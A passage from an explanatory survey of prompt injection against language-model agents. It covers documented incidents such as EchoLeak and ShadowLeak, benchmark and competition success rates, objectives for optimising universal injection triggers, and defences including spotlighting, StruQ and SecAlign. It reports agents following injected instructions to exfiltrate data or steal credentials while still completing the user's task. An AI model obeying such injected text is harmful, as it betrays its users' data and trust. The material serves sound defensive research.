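| The instruction itself | Models learn to follow instructions and separate them poorly from data | 99 | 99 |
| The apparent source | Models learn to trust the format of a conversation | 35 | 76 |
| How easily a check can read the text | Models understand forms of text that many checks miss | 5 | 69 |
| The reason to comply | Models learn from human writing and respond to social pressure | 29 | 67 |
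| The situation | Models are good at role-play | 14 | 4 |
| The form of the response | A reply tends to continue as it began | 8 | 12 |

Disguised text and faked sources were far more common in people's attacks on live defences than in the benchmarks that researchers commonly use to test defences for agents. Several of these benchmarks cover only two to four of the six attack methods, so a defence could score well on one without facing some of the methods that attackers use.

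The competition column doesn't show which methods work. Only about 2 per cent of distinct submissions to this competition and another achieved their goal, so most of the sampled attacks probably failed. Attackers also adapted to one simulated email assistant, and might choose different methods against a coding agent.

Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that having six classes is a working choice. They compared PIAtlas with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class. But 709 of those categories concerned other matters, such as the attacker's goal, and they made the comparison themselves. The labels, which a language model assigned, are fairly reliable. They closely matched the labels that one of the researchers gave to 300 templates without seeing the model's answers.

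### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because the flaw resembles SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. A website might look up a customer by inserting the name a visitor types into a command in SQL, the language that many databases use. A visitor could type punctuation that ends the name early, followed by another command. The database would run that command too, which could reveal or delete records.

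Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's input separately so that the database never interprets the input as part of the command. Willison hoped language models could similarly have one field for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already had a GPT-3 model with separate fields, but text in the data field could still redirect it. Within days, Willison wrote that he knew how to defeat SQL injection but had ["no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection"](Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*).

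In April 2023 he added a note to his original post saying that separate fields looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with current language models.

According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". But in December 2025, David C argued on the agency's behalf that the comparison is dangerous. A database treats commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce the separation, whereas a language model has no such separation to enforce. The comparison may therefore lead people who know web security to expect a complete fix that never comes.

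David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has permissions an attacker lacks and can be tricked into using them on the attacker's behalf. An email assistant is an example because it can read the user's whole mailbox and the sender of an email can't. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks they can only reduce the risk with a language model, and that a product should not use one if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

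Prompt injection and SQL injection both come from joining trusted and untrusted text, but the comparison misleadingly suggests that the same fix would work for both. Willison (2025) overstates the difference in writing that language models are "incapable of considering the source of the tokens". The experiments on role markers described earlier show that a model does respond to signs of where text came from, though an attacker can fake or outweigh them. David C's narrower claim, that current models don't enforce a boundary, fits this evidence better. It is also compatible with a model that resists almost every injection, because such a model can still fail.

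David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same pattern as SQL injection as companies add language models to most of their software. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases, and better defaults followed only after a decade of breaches.

### Documented cases

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented case. Copilot answers questions using an employee's email and files. Researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering an ordinary question, the instructions made it collect confidential information and put it in the answer in a form that caused the employee's software to send it to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

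The root cause was that Copilot placed an outsider's text in the same prompt as internal documents. Several safeguards also failed. Reddy and Gujral explain that the injection classifier missed the email because it looked like a routine request to its human recipient. A filter on Copilot's answers missed one link format, and the rules on which sites the page could contact allowed a Microsoft service that forwarded the request. Copilot could not send email by itself, so removing a sending tool would not have prevented the leak.

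Aim reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, before the public announcement in June. Microsoft knew of no customer whose data had been stolen this way. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection used to extract data from a production system, but researchers were the ones who extracted it. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

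The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent search a connected Gmail inbox for sensitive data and send it to the attacker by visiting a web address that contained it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might not have detected it. Here too, there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

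Coding agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reports a flaw in Amazon's coding tool Kiro. If a user opened a workspace containing an attacker's text and then sent the agent a message, the text could make the agent leak sensitive data.

Established companies may also send prompt injections. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for their operating instructions and for data on the user's machine. It had used the prompts to combat abuse of its services, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). A company may have a legitimate interest in detecting abusive agents, but that doesn't entitle it to give instructions to a customer's agent. Asking for the operating instructions was also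 an attempt at prompt leaking through indirect injection.

Damianakis and Psounis classified thirteen incidents disclosed between 2024 and 2026, including EchoLeak. None used more than three of the six methods in PIAtlas, and many depended mainly on how the text reached the model or how the data got out. The sample is small and skewed towards products connected to tools. Still, it suggests that an attacker often needs only a fairly simple injection if the surrounding software gives the model access to private data and a way to send it elsewhere.

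### How often injections appear and succeed

Injections are rare on the web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite a Google measurement in which malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither figure measures how many injections worked. An average over the web may understate the risk to a particular user, because an attacker can email a target directly or choose pages that agents are likely to visit. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents this way.

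*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents obey injections by testing 19 models on 40 computing tasks, such as fixing errors and deploying software. (This is a different team from the Nguyen and colleagues who studied jailbreak benchmarks.) Each model worked in an isolated environment where it could run one command at a time. The researchers planted instructions where the agent would encounter them during the task, including in files, file names and program output. Their 56 attacks had goals such as stealing credentials, creating an administrator account or installing unverified software.

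The study recorded 41,824 attacked runs, of which 26,220 had no added defence. The rates below come from the undefended runs. Each run counts as one attempt, and the study measured success in two ways. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the record and decided whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Merely noticing or quoting the injected text did not count. Separately, an automatic check looked for concrete evidence, such as a stolen file or a changed credential. The table shows selected models, in per cent:

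| Model | Success, judged by a model | Success, automatic check | User's task completed, no attack | User's task completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8 | 27.1 | 77.5 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 19.6 | 92.5 | 87.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 75.0 | 52.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2 | 11.4 | 62.5 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.2 | 18.5 | 60.0 | 46.1 |
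| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9 | 36.2 | 92.5 | 69.3 |
| Average of all models | 19.6 | 15.4 | 63.2 | 51.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate, the lowest in the first column, isn't evidence of robustness because a spending limit cut its runs short and gave many attacks less chance to succeed. For both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the automatic check found more successes than the judging model did. The judging model agreed only moderately with human reviewers and tended to miss successful attacks, so some figures in the first column are probably too low.

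GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a legitimate step in the task and carried it out along with the user's work. It completed the task in 94.3 per cent of attacked runs and followed the injection in 26.3 per cent, so it must have done both in at least 20.6 per cent. In those runs, a user who checked only whether the work was done would have found nothing wrong. Explicit refusals were rare, at 1 per cent or less for every model.

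More capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 did worse than the smaller GPT-5 Nano, against which the judge found that attacks succeeded in 8.4 per cent of runs, and scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test were only weakly related to resistance. Models that normally took more steps to finish a task tended to be more vulnerable. But within any one model, longer runs were no more likely to be compromised, so the extra steps may not be the cause.

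The software around the model can also affect whether an attack succeeds. The researchers repeated 456 successful combinations of model, task and attack in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents with more structured tools. Only 22.4 per cent succeeded again. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because the original experiment ran each combination once and a repeat in the same software might also have failed. Even so, the rates in the table describe a model in one particular setup, not the risk in a finished product.

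The 19 models don't include the newest ones, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the averages are not an estimate for current frontier models. The attacks also came from a fixed set, whereas a real attacker could keep rewriting one until it worked. In a large public competition that Nguyen and colleagues cite, participants who could rewrite their attacks found successful injections against all 13 models, including leading models with defences in place.

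## What universal triggers and prompt injections share

The universal triggers of 2019 and today's prompt injections are both text that someone adds to a model's input to control its output. If they are the same kind of attack, much of what researchers learned about triggers, including how to defend against them, should also apply to prompt injection. They are the same only if both kinds of attacker face the same problem, their solutions carry over to new inputs and new models in similar ways, and both exploit the same weakness. The evidence is good for the first condition, mixed for the second and fairly poor for the third.

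### Writing for a prompt the attacker cannot see

Wallace and colleagues imagined their question-answering attack being carried out by someone who edits a web page without knowing what visitors will ask about it. An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection is in much the same position. Someone who emails an injection to a stranger's assistant can't see the system prompt, the user's question or the other messages the assistant reads at the same time.

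Pasquini and colleagues turned this problem into a search in *Neural Exec*. Their attacker controls one text that an application reads, but doesn't know the application's task or how its prompt template will use the text. They split an injection into the payload and an injection trigger, which makes the model treat the payload as an instruction. The trigger has two parts, one on each side of the payload. With an ideal trigger, the model would respond as if the payload were the whole prompt, so they searched for

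best injection trigger = the t that maximises E[ P(r(p) | prompt s, containing text g with t around p) ]

Here *p* is the payload, *r(p)* is the model's reply to the payload alone, *s* is the application's prompt and *g* is innocent text around the injection. *E* is the average over many payloads, prompts and texts.

The 2019 objective varied the input but kept the desired output fixed. Pasquini and colleagues also varied the desired output, because each payload has its own correct reply. In one test, they hid a request to name some famous paintings in code that the application was supposed to document. Wallace and colleagues had already found some evidence in 2019 that a trigger could be separated from its payload, because their finished triggers still worked when they changed the planted answer. But they replaced one person with another and one date with another, whereas Pasquini and colleagues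 wanted a trigger that would work with any task.

They assembled prompts from interchangeable parts, which allowed about a million combinations, and took payloads from a collection of about 50,000 instructions. Using a modified version of Zou and colleagues' search for jailbreak suffixes, they found one trigger for each of four open models. The triggers succeeded 91 per cent of the time on average on 100 prompts and payloads not used in the search. Each was at least twice as effective as the best of twelve handwritten triggers on the same model.

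The models were small, and the measure was generous because it counted cases in which the model did the attacker's task alongside the original one. The judge was a language model that was also one of the four targets.

The 91 per cent rate also applies only when the injection reaches the model. Many applications cut documents into chunks and pass on only those that seem relevant to the user's question, so they may split an injection or leave it out. Pasquini and colleagues designed their triggers to survive this, and with chunks of 500 characters, about 80 per cent of the injections got through intact. If the two rates are independent, the whole attack would work about 73 per cent of the time.

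### Injections that leave the user's task running

Making a model drop its task is often not enough, because the user may notice. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, searched for injections with three kinds of goal. The model could give one fixed reply whatever the user asked, give a fixed message and then answer the user, or work the attacker's content into an answer to the user's request. Their objective again covers many possible surroundings:

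best injection = the s that minimises Σ −log P(target reply | instruction i, data d, s), summed over instructions and data

The target is different for each instruction, except with the fixed reply. For example, an email assistant might have to say that it can't summarise this particular message until the user sends some private information.

The search used only five training examples. On 1,400 test cases across seven tasks, the injections produced the fixed reply 81 per cent of the time in Llama 2 7B. They achieved the other two goals 35 and 34 per cent of the time, as judged by a keyword check and a language model. These goals are probably harder because the model needs the rest of the prompt to answer the user, whereas a string that makes the model ignore the rest of the prompt can still produce a fixed reply.

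Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that their search for prompt injections is harder than the search for a jailbreak suffix, because a jailbreaker usually knows the context. A jailbreaker writes the request and can adjust the suffix to suit it, whereas an indirect injection has to be written for requests that other people will make later. This is a good reason to see injections, more than jailbreak suffixes, as the successors of the 2019 triggers.

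Attackers can see more in some cases than in others, though. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) attacked an agent that used Llama 3.1 8B to browse the web. In one experiment, the attacker knew the page but not the visitor's goal. For each of five websites, the researchers optimised a trigger over 25 goals and tested it on 200 others. It produced the attacker's chosen action at least 83 per cent of the time on every site.

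In another experiment, the attacker didn't know the page. The researchers optimised one trigger over eight login pages to make the agent send the user's login details to a third party. On eleven other login pages, the agent leaked both the username and the password three times, and at least one of them six times. As one would expect, this success rate is much lower than when the attacker knew the page. But the two experiments don't measure exactly how much knowing the page helps, because eleven pages are too few for a precise rate and the attacker's goal was different.

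Even a strong trigger can fail on known pages because of the surrounding context. Many of these failures occurred when the user's instruction pointed to one obvious action, such as clicking a particular logo. Others occurred when the model began by reasoning about the goal, as its prompt suggested, instead of acting at once.

Averaging over many requests seems to be what makes a string universal on some models but not on others. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested jailbreak suffixes, each optimised on a single request. They worked on other requests 51.3 per cent of the time on Mistral 7B, but less than 1 per cent of the time on Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B. The suffix that Zou and colleagues averaged over 25 requests worked on almost every new request to Vicuna 7B. The experiments differed in other ways, but the gap is so large that averaging probably explains much of it.

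### Plain English as a universal trigger

A person can also write text that works in many settings without using a search to find it, because a plain English instruction means much the same in one email as in another. But in tests by Liu, Yu and colleagues, handwritten injections failed every time, across all tasks and goals. That result covers only one model and the attacks they chose, and more recent evidence suggests that such injections can work.

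Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, compared the two kinds of injection in long documents, which ran from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The model had to review a paper, screen a CV, review a code change or summarise an email thread, with 100 artificial examples of each. The attacker wanted a high score for the paper, a place on the shortlist, approval of the code or a link in the summary. Besides five older handwritten attacks, the researchers tried a new one that impersonates someone with authority over the task, such as a senior engineer. They also tried two attacks optimised with gradients, one reusable across documents and the other made afresh for each document. The table gives success rates on Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

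| Task | Best older handwritten attack | New handwritten attack | Reusable optimised attack | Attack optimised for each document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CV screening | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Email summary | 25 | 70 | 71 | 81 |
| Code review | 34 | 87 | 87 | 92 |

Liu, Jia and colleagues conclude that optimised attacks are the stronger threat. The table supports this when the comparison is with the older handwritten attacks, but the reusable optimised attack is no better than the new handwritten one. Optimising for each document may help a little, though with 100 examples per task the differences of 11 and 5 points could be partly due to chance. Elsewhere, the paper gives higher figures, 97 per cent for email and 94 per cent for code, for what appears to be the same handwritten attack on the same undefended model. If those figures are right, the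 handwritten attack did better than every optimised one.

This seems to contradict *Neural Exec*, where optimised triggers easily beat handwritten attacks, but the two papers used different kinds of handwritten attack. Pasquini and colleagues compared their triggers with generic instructions telling a model to drop its task. The new attack in *LongPIBench* is written for each scenario and gives the model a reason to favour the attacker's paper or code. It can be reused on any document of the same kind but must be rewritten for another kind. Knowing roughly what an application does may therefore help an attacker about as much as having the model's gradients.

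The handwritten attack is also far easier to obtain. Averaged over the four tasks, it succeeded 61 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6, a model whose weights are not public. Without any attack, the model gave the output the attacker wanted 8 per cent of the time.

Attackers still benefit from automation, but they increasingly automate with models that rewrite ordinary text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that a black-box search using such a model did substantially better against agents than a gradient search, which was unstable with a reasonable amount of compute. *Learning to Inject* (2026) also found that a trained attacker model did much better against agents than fixed templates.

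### A competition with 13 models

A public competition provides much more evidence on whether injections work in new scenarios and on new models. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AISI, several AI developers and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which discusses the project in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times.

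In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and then give the user a final answer with no sign of it. In one, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controlled the text of a marketing message and had to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Participants beat all 13 models, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools through text were the most vulnerable, at 4.8 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for agents that operated a screen and 2.5 per cent for coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the model rankings, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. All 13 models are from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released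 stronger ones.

The rules gave participants several advantages over a real attacker. They could read the whole conversation before writing the injection, knew which action they had to cause, and could see which tools the agent had already used. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any extra filters, and most of the models ran without their reasoning mode. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single attempt.

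That goes a little too far, because the concealment rule made success harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, and many attackers would not care if the user found out. The rates also average over beginners and experts. A few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes, and an expert's chance per attempt would be higher than the average.

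### One template in 21 scenarios

Dziemian and colleagues looked for reuse by grouping successful attacks with nearly the same wording. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All of them presented the situation as a simulation with its own controls, and they differed from one another by only a sentence or a few words.

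This looks like a manual version of the split in *Neural Exec*, where the frame stays the same and the payload changes. But the participant in the competition could read each scenario and adjust the text to fit, so the result shows that a template is easy to adapt, not that a fixed string works in a context its author has never seen.

The group also includes only successes. Nine models and 21 scenarios make 189 combinations, so 63 attacks cover at most a third of them. Some of the others may have been tried without success, but the published grouping doesn't show how many. The researchers call such attacks "universal", but the word means less here than it did in 2019, when every input on which a trigger failed counted against its success rate.

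### Attacks that beat the strongest model

To test transfer directly, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked 25 to 64 per cent of the time on other vulnerable models, but only 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

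Attacks often failed when rerun on a model they had already worked on. Reruns on the Claude and GPT models succeeded in at least half of cases, so a transfer rate of 44 to 81 per cent is high. With 44 attacks, however, chance alone could move each of these rates by 12 to 15 points in either direction.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that get past strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that models differ mainly in how strong an attack has to be to beat them, so anything strong enough for the toughest model will usually beat the rest, whatever weakness it exploits. The choice of attacks may also have helped them transfer between models, because all 44 came from scenarios in which someone had beaten Opus 4.5, and those scenarios may be easy on any model. Participants could also adapt an attack that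 had worked on one model for use on another, which would make transfer look better than it is.

Even the simpler explanation implies that the models have something in common. If their weaknesses were unrelated, an attack's success against Opus 4.5 would barely help predict its success against other models.

Two smaller studies found the same pattern. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), when an injection succeeded against GPT-5 on a task, injection also succeeded against other models on that task 82.5 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 39.1 per cent for tasks on which an injection succeeded against DeepSeek-R1. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) studied injections in academic papers reviewed by AI. Injections optimised on GPT-5 raised the scores DeepSeek gave by 2.72 points, while those optimised on DeepSeek raised the scores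 GPT-5 gave by only 0.15. The DeepSeek injections were mostly short, blunt commands, and the GPT-5 ones were longer and more elaborate.

Attackers would most like to build an attack on a small open model and use it on a large commercial one, but studies disagree on whether this works. Hofer and colleagues found that reusable injections worked on new tasks and in new domains, but that those optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. *SEAL* (2026), by contrast, reports that triggers optimised on small open models worked against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. The two studies used different attacks, so both results may be right.

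Strings of gibberish have transferred less reliably. Johnson and colleagues' web-page triggers failed on two other open models. The *Neural Exec* trigger for one model did worse than the best handwritten trigger on two of the three others. When Pasquini and colleagues started the search from a handwritten trigger instead of random tokens, the resulting trigger was slightly weaker on the model it was optimized for but clearly better than the handwritten triggers on the others. These results fit the idea that transfer depends on what models share. They have all learned to read English, but an odd sequence of tokens may affect only the model whose gradients produced it.

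### Whether the same weakness explains both

The best-understood triggers of 2019 exploited accidental patterns in the training data, such as words that appeared mostly in contradictions. Nobody wanted the models to rely on these patterns, and a dataset without them would have taught the task at least as well.

A prompt injection exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions, which developers do want. If the user had typed the payload, carrying it out would often have been correct. The model's mistake is to attribute the instruction to the wrong source. Ye and colleagues found that models identify a speaker largely by style. They measured this confusion before the model wrote its first word, and the measurement predicted whether an attack would succeed. Text that imitated a model's own reasoning succeeded about 60 per cent of the time on frontier models that almost never failed without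 it.

Universal triggers and prompt injections may still share a cause. In most training conversations, text that sounds like a command comes from someone entitled to give one. A model can therefore learn to treat a commanding style as a sign of authority, much as the older models learned to treat certain words as a sign of contradiction. In both cases, the model relies on a clue that was usually right in training, and an attacker supplies that clue where it is wrong.

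The triggers in *Neural Exec* fit this account well. Pasquini and colleagues barred the search from using the exact markers that a model's chat template puts around instructions, and it found near-copies of them. It also favoured the symbols that end a comment or close a bracket in computer code, which the researchers interpret as a signal that the earlier text is over. They then used such patterns to write a trigger by hand. It beat the older handwritten triggers on all five models they tried, and was about five times as successful on a version of ChatGPT that the search had never used. The new trigger combined several patterns with a reworded command, so the test doesn't show which of them mattered.

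But the account works only at this very general level, and it fails on the points that matter most for a defence, including whether the weakness can be removed. A developer can rebalance a dataset until a word no longer predicts a label, but a model that stopped responding to instructions would be useless. Nor can the model ignore every instruction in an email or on a web page, because users can delegate authority to such text. In the 2019 tasks, the correct label depended only on the text, whereas whether a model should follow a sentence depends on who wrote it and what the user has agreed to, so the same sentence can be right to follow in one prompt and wrong in another.

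An accidental association also limits what an attacker can achieve, because it can only push a model towards related outputs. The attacker therefore needs a new trigger, or at least a new planted answer, for each goal. With a payload, the attacker can request anything the model is able to do, including things the attacker could not do alone. The attacker can also try to persuade the model. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition's attacks into 27 strategies, and one of the three most successful was promising the model rewards or threatening it with punishment. Unlike a trigger word that merely happened to be common in contradictions, a threat has to be understood to work.

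The clearest evidence that a model can have one weakness without the other is the test, described earlier, of Jev, a current commercial classifier. Plain commands always failed against it, but suffixes that contained no command often worked. Jev writes no text, so a model that can act on commands might behave differently. A developer who has dealt with one of these attacks should still test for the other separately.

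### The three attacks side by side

Jailbreak suffixes resemble the 2019 triggers in that both are usually gibberish produced by a gradient search. They differ from most injections because the user adds the suffix and gets the answer they wanted, whereas the user is usually the victim of an indirect injection.

They also differ in the access they require. A handwritten injection never needed white-box access to a model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) says that attackers can make a jailbreak for a single request with black-box access, but that no black-box method produced a universal one for large frontier models. An attacker would therefore have to optimise a universal jailbreak on an open model and rely on transfer. FAR.AI's more recent tests found cheap universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, which suggests that this limit no longer applies to every commercial model, although it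 may still apply to gibberish suffixes.

| | Universal triggers of 2019 | Optimised jailbreak suffixes | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker reuses | The whole string, for one kind of output | The suffix, with a new harmful request each time | The injection trigger or a handwritten frame, with a new payload |
| Who places the text | Anyone who can add to the input, such as the author of a review or web page | The user | The user if direct, or the author of an email, web page or file if indirect |
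| Who is harmed | People who rely on the model's answer | Mostly other people, if the user acts on the answer | The developer if direct, and usually the user if indirect |
| Whether a person can read it | Usually not | Usually not | Yes if handwritten, but often not if optimised with gradients |
| Access needed to make it | White-box access to the target or a similar model | White-box access to at least one open model | None beyond placing the text if handwritten, black-box for automated rewriting, white-box for gradient search |
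| Access needed to use it | A way to add text to the input | A way to send the model a request | A way to put text where the model will read it |

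## Marking untrusted text and training models to rank instructions

Some defences against prompt injection try to help the model itself distinguish instructions from untrusted text. The simplest add a few words to the prompt, which any developer can do. Others go further and change how the model represents text, which requires access to its weights.

### Repeating the task and marking the text

A developer can warn the model not to follow instructions in a document. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that it made almost no difference.

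Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. In the email assistant, the software would add a line below the landlord's email, reminding the model that the user wants a summary of at most three sentences. An injection in the email is then no longer the last instruction the model reads. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes sandwiching as good for both security and usefulness, and uses it in its main agent tests. But with sandwiching as the only defence, the open model Llama 3.3 70B still made the attacker's tool call in 53.8 per cent of cases on InjecAgent, a benchmark of about a thousand simulated tool calls.

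Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues developed at Microsoft, changes the untrusted text so that its origin is visible throughout. They tested three versions:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the email, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey anything in between.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so the model reads "An^engineer^will^inspect^the^boiler" and the system prompt explains what the symbol means.
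- Encoding rewrites the whole email in a code such as base64, in which "boiler" becomes "Ym9pbGVy", and the model has to decode it to write the summary.

The test used 1,000 artificial documents, each containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction in roughly 50 to 60 per cent of summarisation attempts. Delimiting roughly halved this rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1 per cent and encoding reduced it to zero. In question answering, the rates were 8.0 per cent with datamarking and 1.8 per cent with encoding. An attack counted as successful only if it took over the whole reply, so a summary that also contained the keyword did not count. Many real attackers would need only a partial success, such as one false sentence in a summary.

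Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four ordinary language tests. Encoding lowered them sharply because the model made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 processed encoded text well on most tests. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

Spotlighting depends on the attacker being unable to reproduce the marks. Anyone who knows the delimiters can write a fake closing one, so Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiting. They suggest using a new random marker for each request when datamarking. If the marker is five symbols drawn from a set of 30, an attacker has one chance in 30⁵, or about 24 million, of guessing it.

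It is not clear why marking works. Hines and colleagues suspect that it moves the text into a different region of the model's internal representations, but they say they don't know. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers another explanation. Google's version inserted a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body, and further experiments suggested that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of injection triggers. If so, marking works more by disrupting the attack than by showing the model where the text came from, and it should help less against injections whose effect doesn't depend on particular tokens.

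### Learned defensive prefixes

A developer with access to the model's weights can search for a defence instead of writing one. Li and Liang's prefixes, described earlier, were sets of numbers that training adjusted to improve a model's performance on a task. The same kind of optimisation can produce a defensive prefix:

best defence = the v that maximises E[ log P(correct reply | prompt, v, text containing an attack) ]

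Here *v* is the set of learned vectors. This objective is close to the one for finding a universal trigger, but the desired reply is different and the defender isn't limited to real tokens.

Yang and colleagues, who measured how often commercial applications leak their system prompts, built a defence of this type called AREA. They had noticed that during a successful leak, the model's attention moves away from the instruction to keep the prompt secret and towards the attacker's request. AREA inserts learned vectors between the secrecy instruction and the user's text to keep attention on that instruction. On the researchers' own benchmark, it resisted leaks about as well as the best earlier methods, which replace the entire system prompt with learned vectors, and its average usability was more than 33 per cent higher. The tests covered only prompt leaking, so they don't establish that such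 vectors would stop instructions in an email from redirecting an assistant.

### StruQ: a separator the attacker cannot type

Training can change how a model responds to marks in its input. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) first changes the prompt format. Its software takes the developer's instruction and the untrusted data as separate inputs and joins them with reserved special tokens. It deletes any copies of those tokens from the data and repeats the deletion until none remain, because removing one from the middle of a string can join the text on either side into another.

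The separator means little to the model until training gives it a meaning. The researchers took ordinary examples, each with an instruction *p*, data *d* and a good reply *r*, and added the instruction and data from another example, *p′* and *d′*, to the data:

loss = −log P(r | instruction p, data d + p′ + d′)

The target is still *r*, so the model learns to answer the instruction before the separator and ignore the one after it. Half of the examples stayed clean to preserve the model's usefulness. A quarter received only an added instruction, and the remaining quarter received a fake reply before the added instruction, as if the original task were already finished. Examples without data stayed unchanged.

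The team tested 7-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral models on 208 examples, mostly with an injection that asked for one fixed word. Several handwritten attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time on the undefended models, but none succeeded more than 2 per cent of the time after training. Attacks optimised with gradients still succeeded more than half the time. The team measured general usefulness by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's replies to those of an older model. After training, this rate went from 67.2 to 67.6 per cent for Llama and from 80.0 to 78.7 per cent for Mistral.

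StruQ assumes that the developer can separate all text into instructions and data, and that the model should never obey anything in the data. This suits a summariser, but it works less well for an assistant whose user has asked it to follow the instructions in an email, because the training contains no examples of obeying instructions in the data.

### SecAlign: teaching the model which reply to avoid

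StruQ makes the right reply more likely but doesn't directly make the wrong one less likely. For a classifier with two labels these amount to the same thing. A language model can produce an enormous number of replies, so the right one can become more likely while the attacker's barely changes. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore used preference optimisation, with training pairs such as this one:

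- **Input:** an instruction to write a Python function for the task in the data, where the data reads "Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist?"
- **Preferred reply:** a function that tests for prime numbers
- **Rejected reply:** a statement that dinosaurs are extinct

Nobody has to write attacks or judge replies by hand, because both replies come from an existing dataset. The loss compares the model with a copy from before the training:

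loss = −log σ( β × [change in log P(preferred) − change in log P(rejected)] )

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the changes count. At the start of training, both changes are zero, so σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then lowers the rejected reply's log-probability by 30 and leaves the preferred reply's unchanged, the bracket is 30, σ(0.1 × 30) is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. The model can therefore reduce the loss just by making the attacker's reply less likely, which StruQ's loss doesn't reward.

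On Llama 3 8B, the strongest optimised attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time without a defence, 45 per cent with StruQ and 8 per cent with SecAlign. On Mistral 7B, the rates were 89, 27 and 1 per cent. Handwritten attacks failed every time. The researchers found no loss of usefulness, but they tested this on general requests, not on tasks that required tools.

### When security comes from doing nothing

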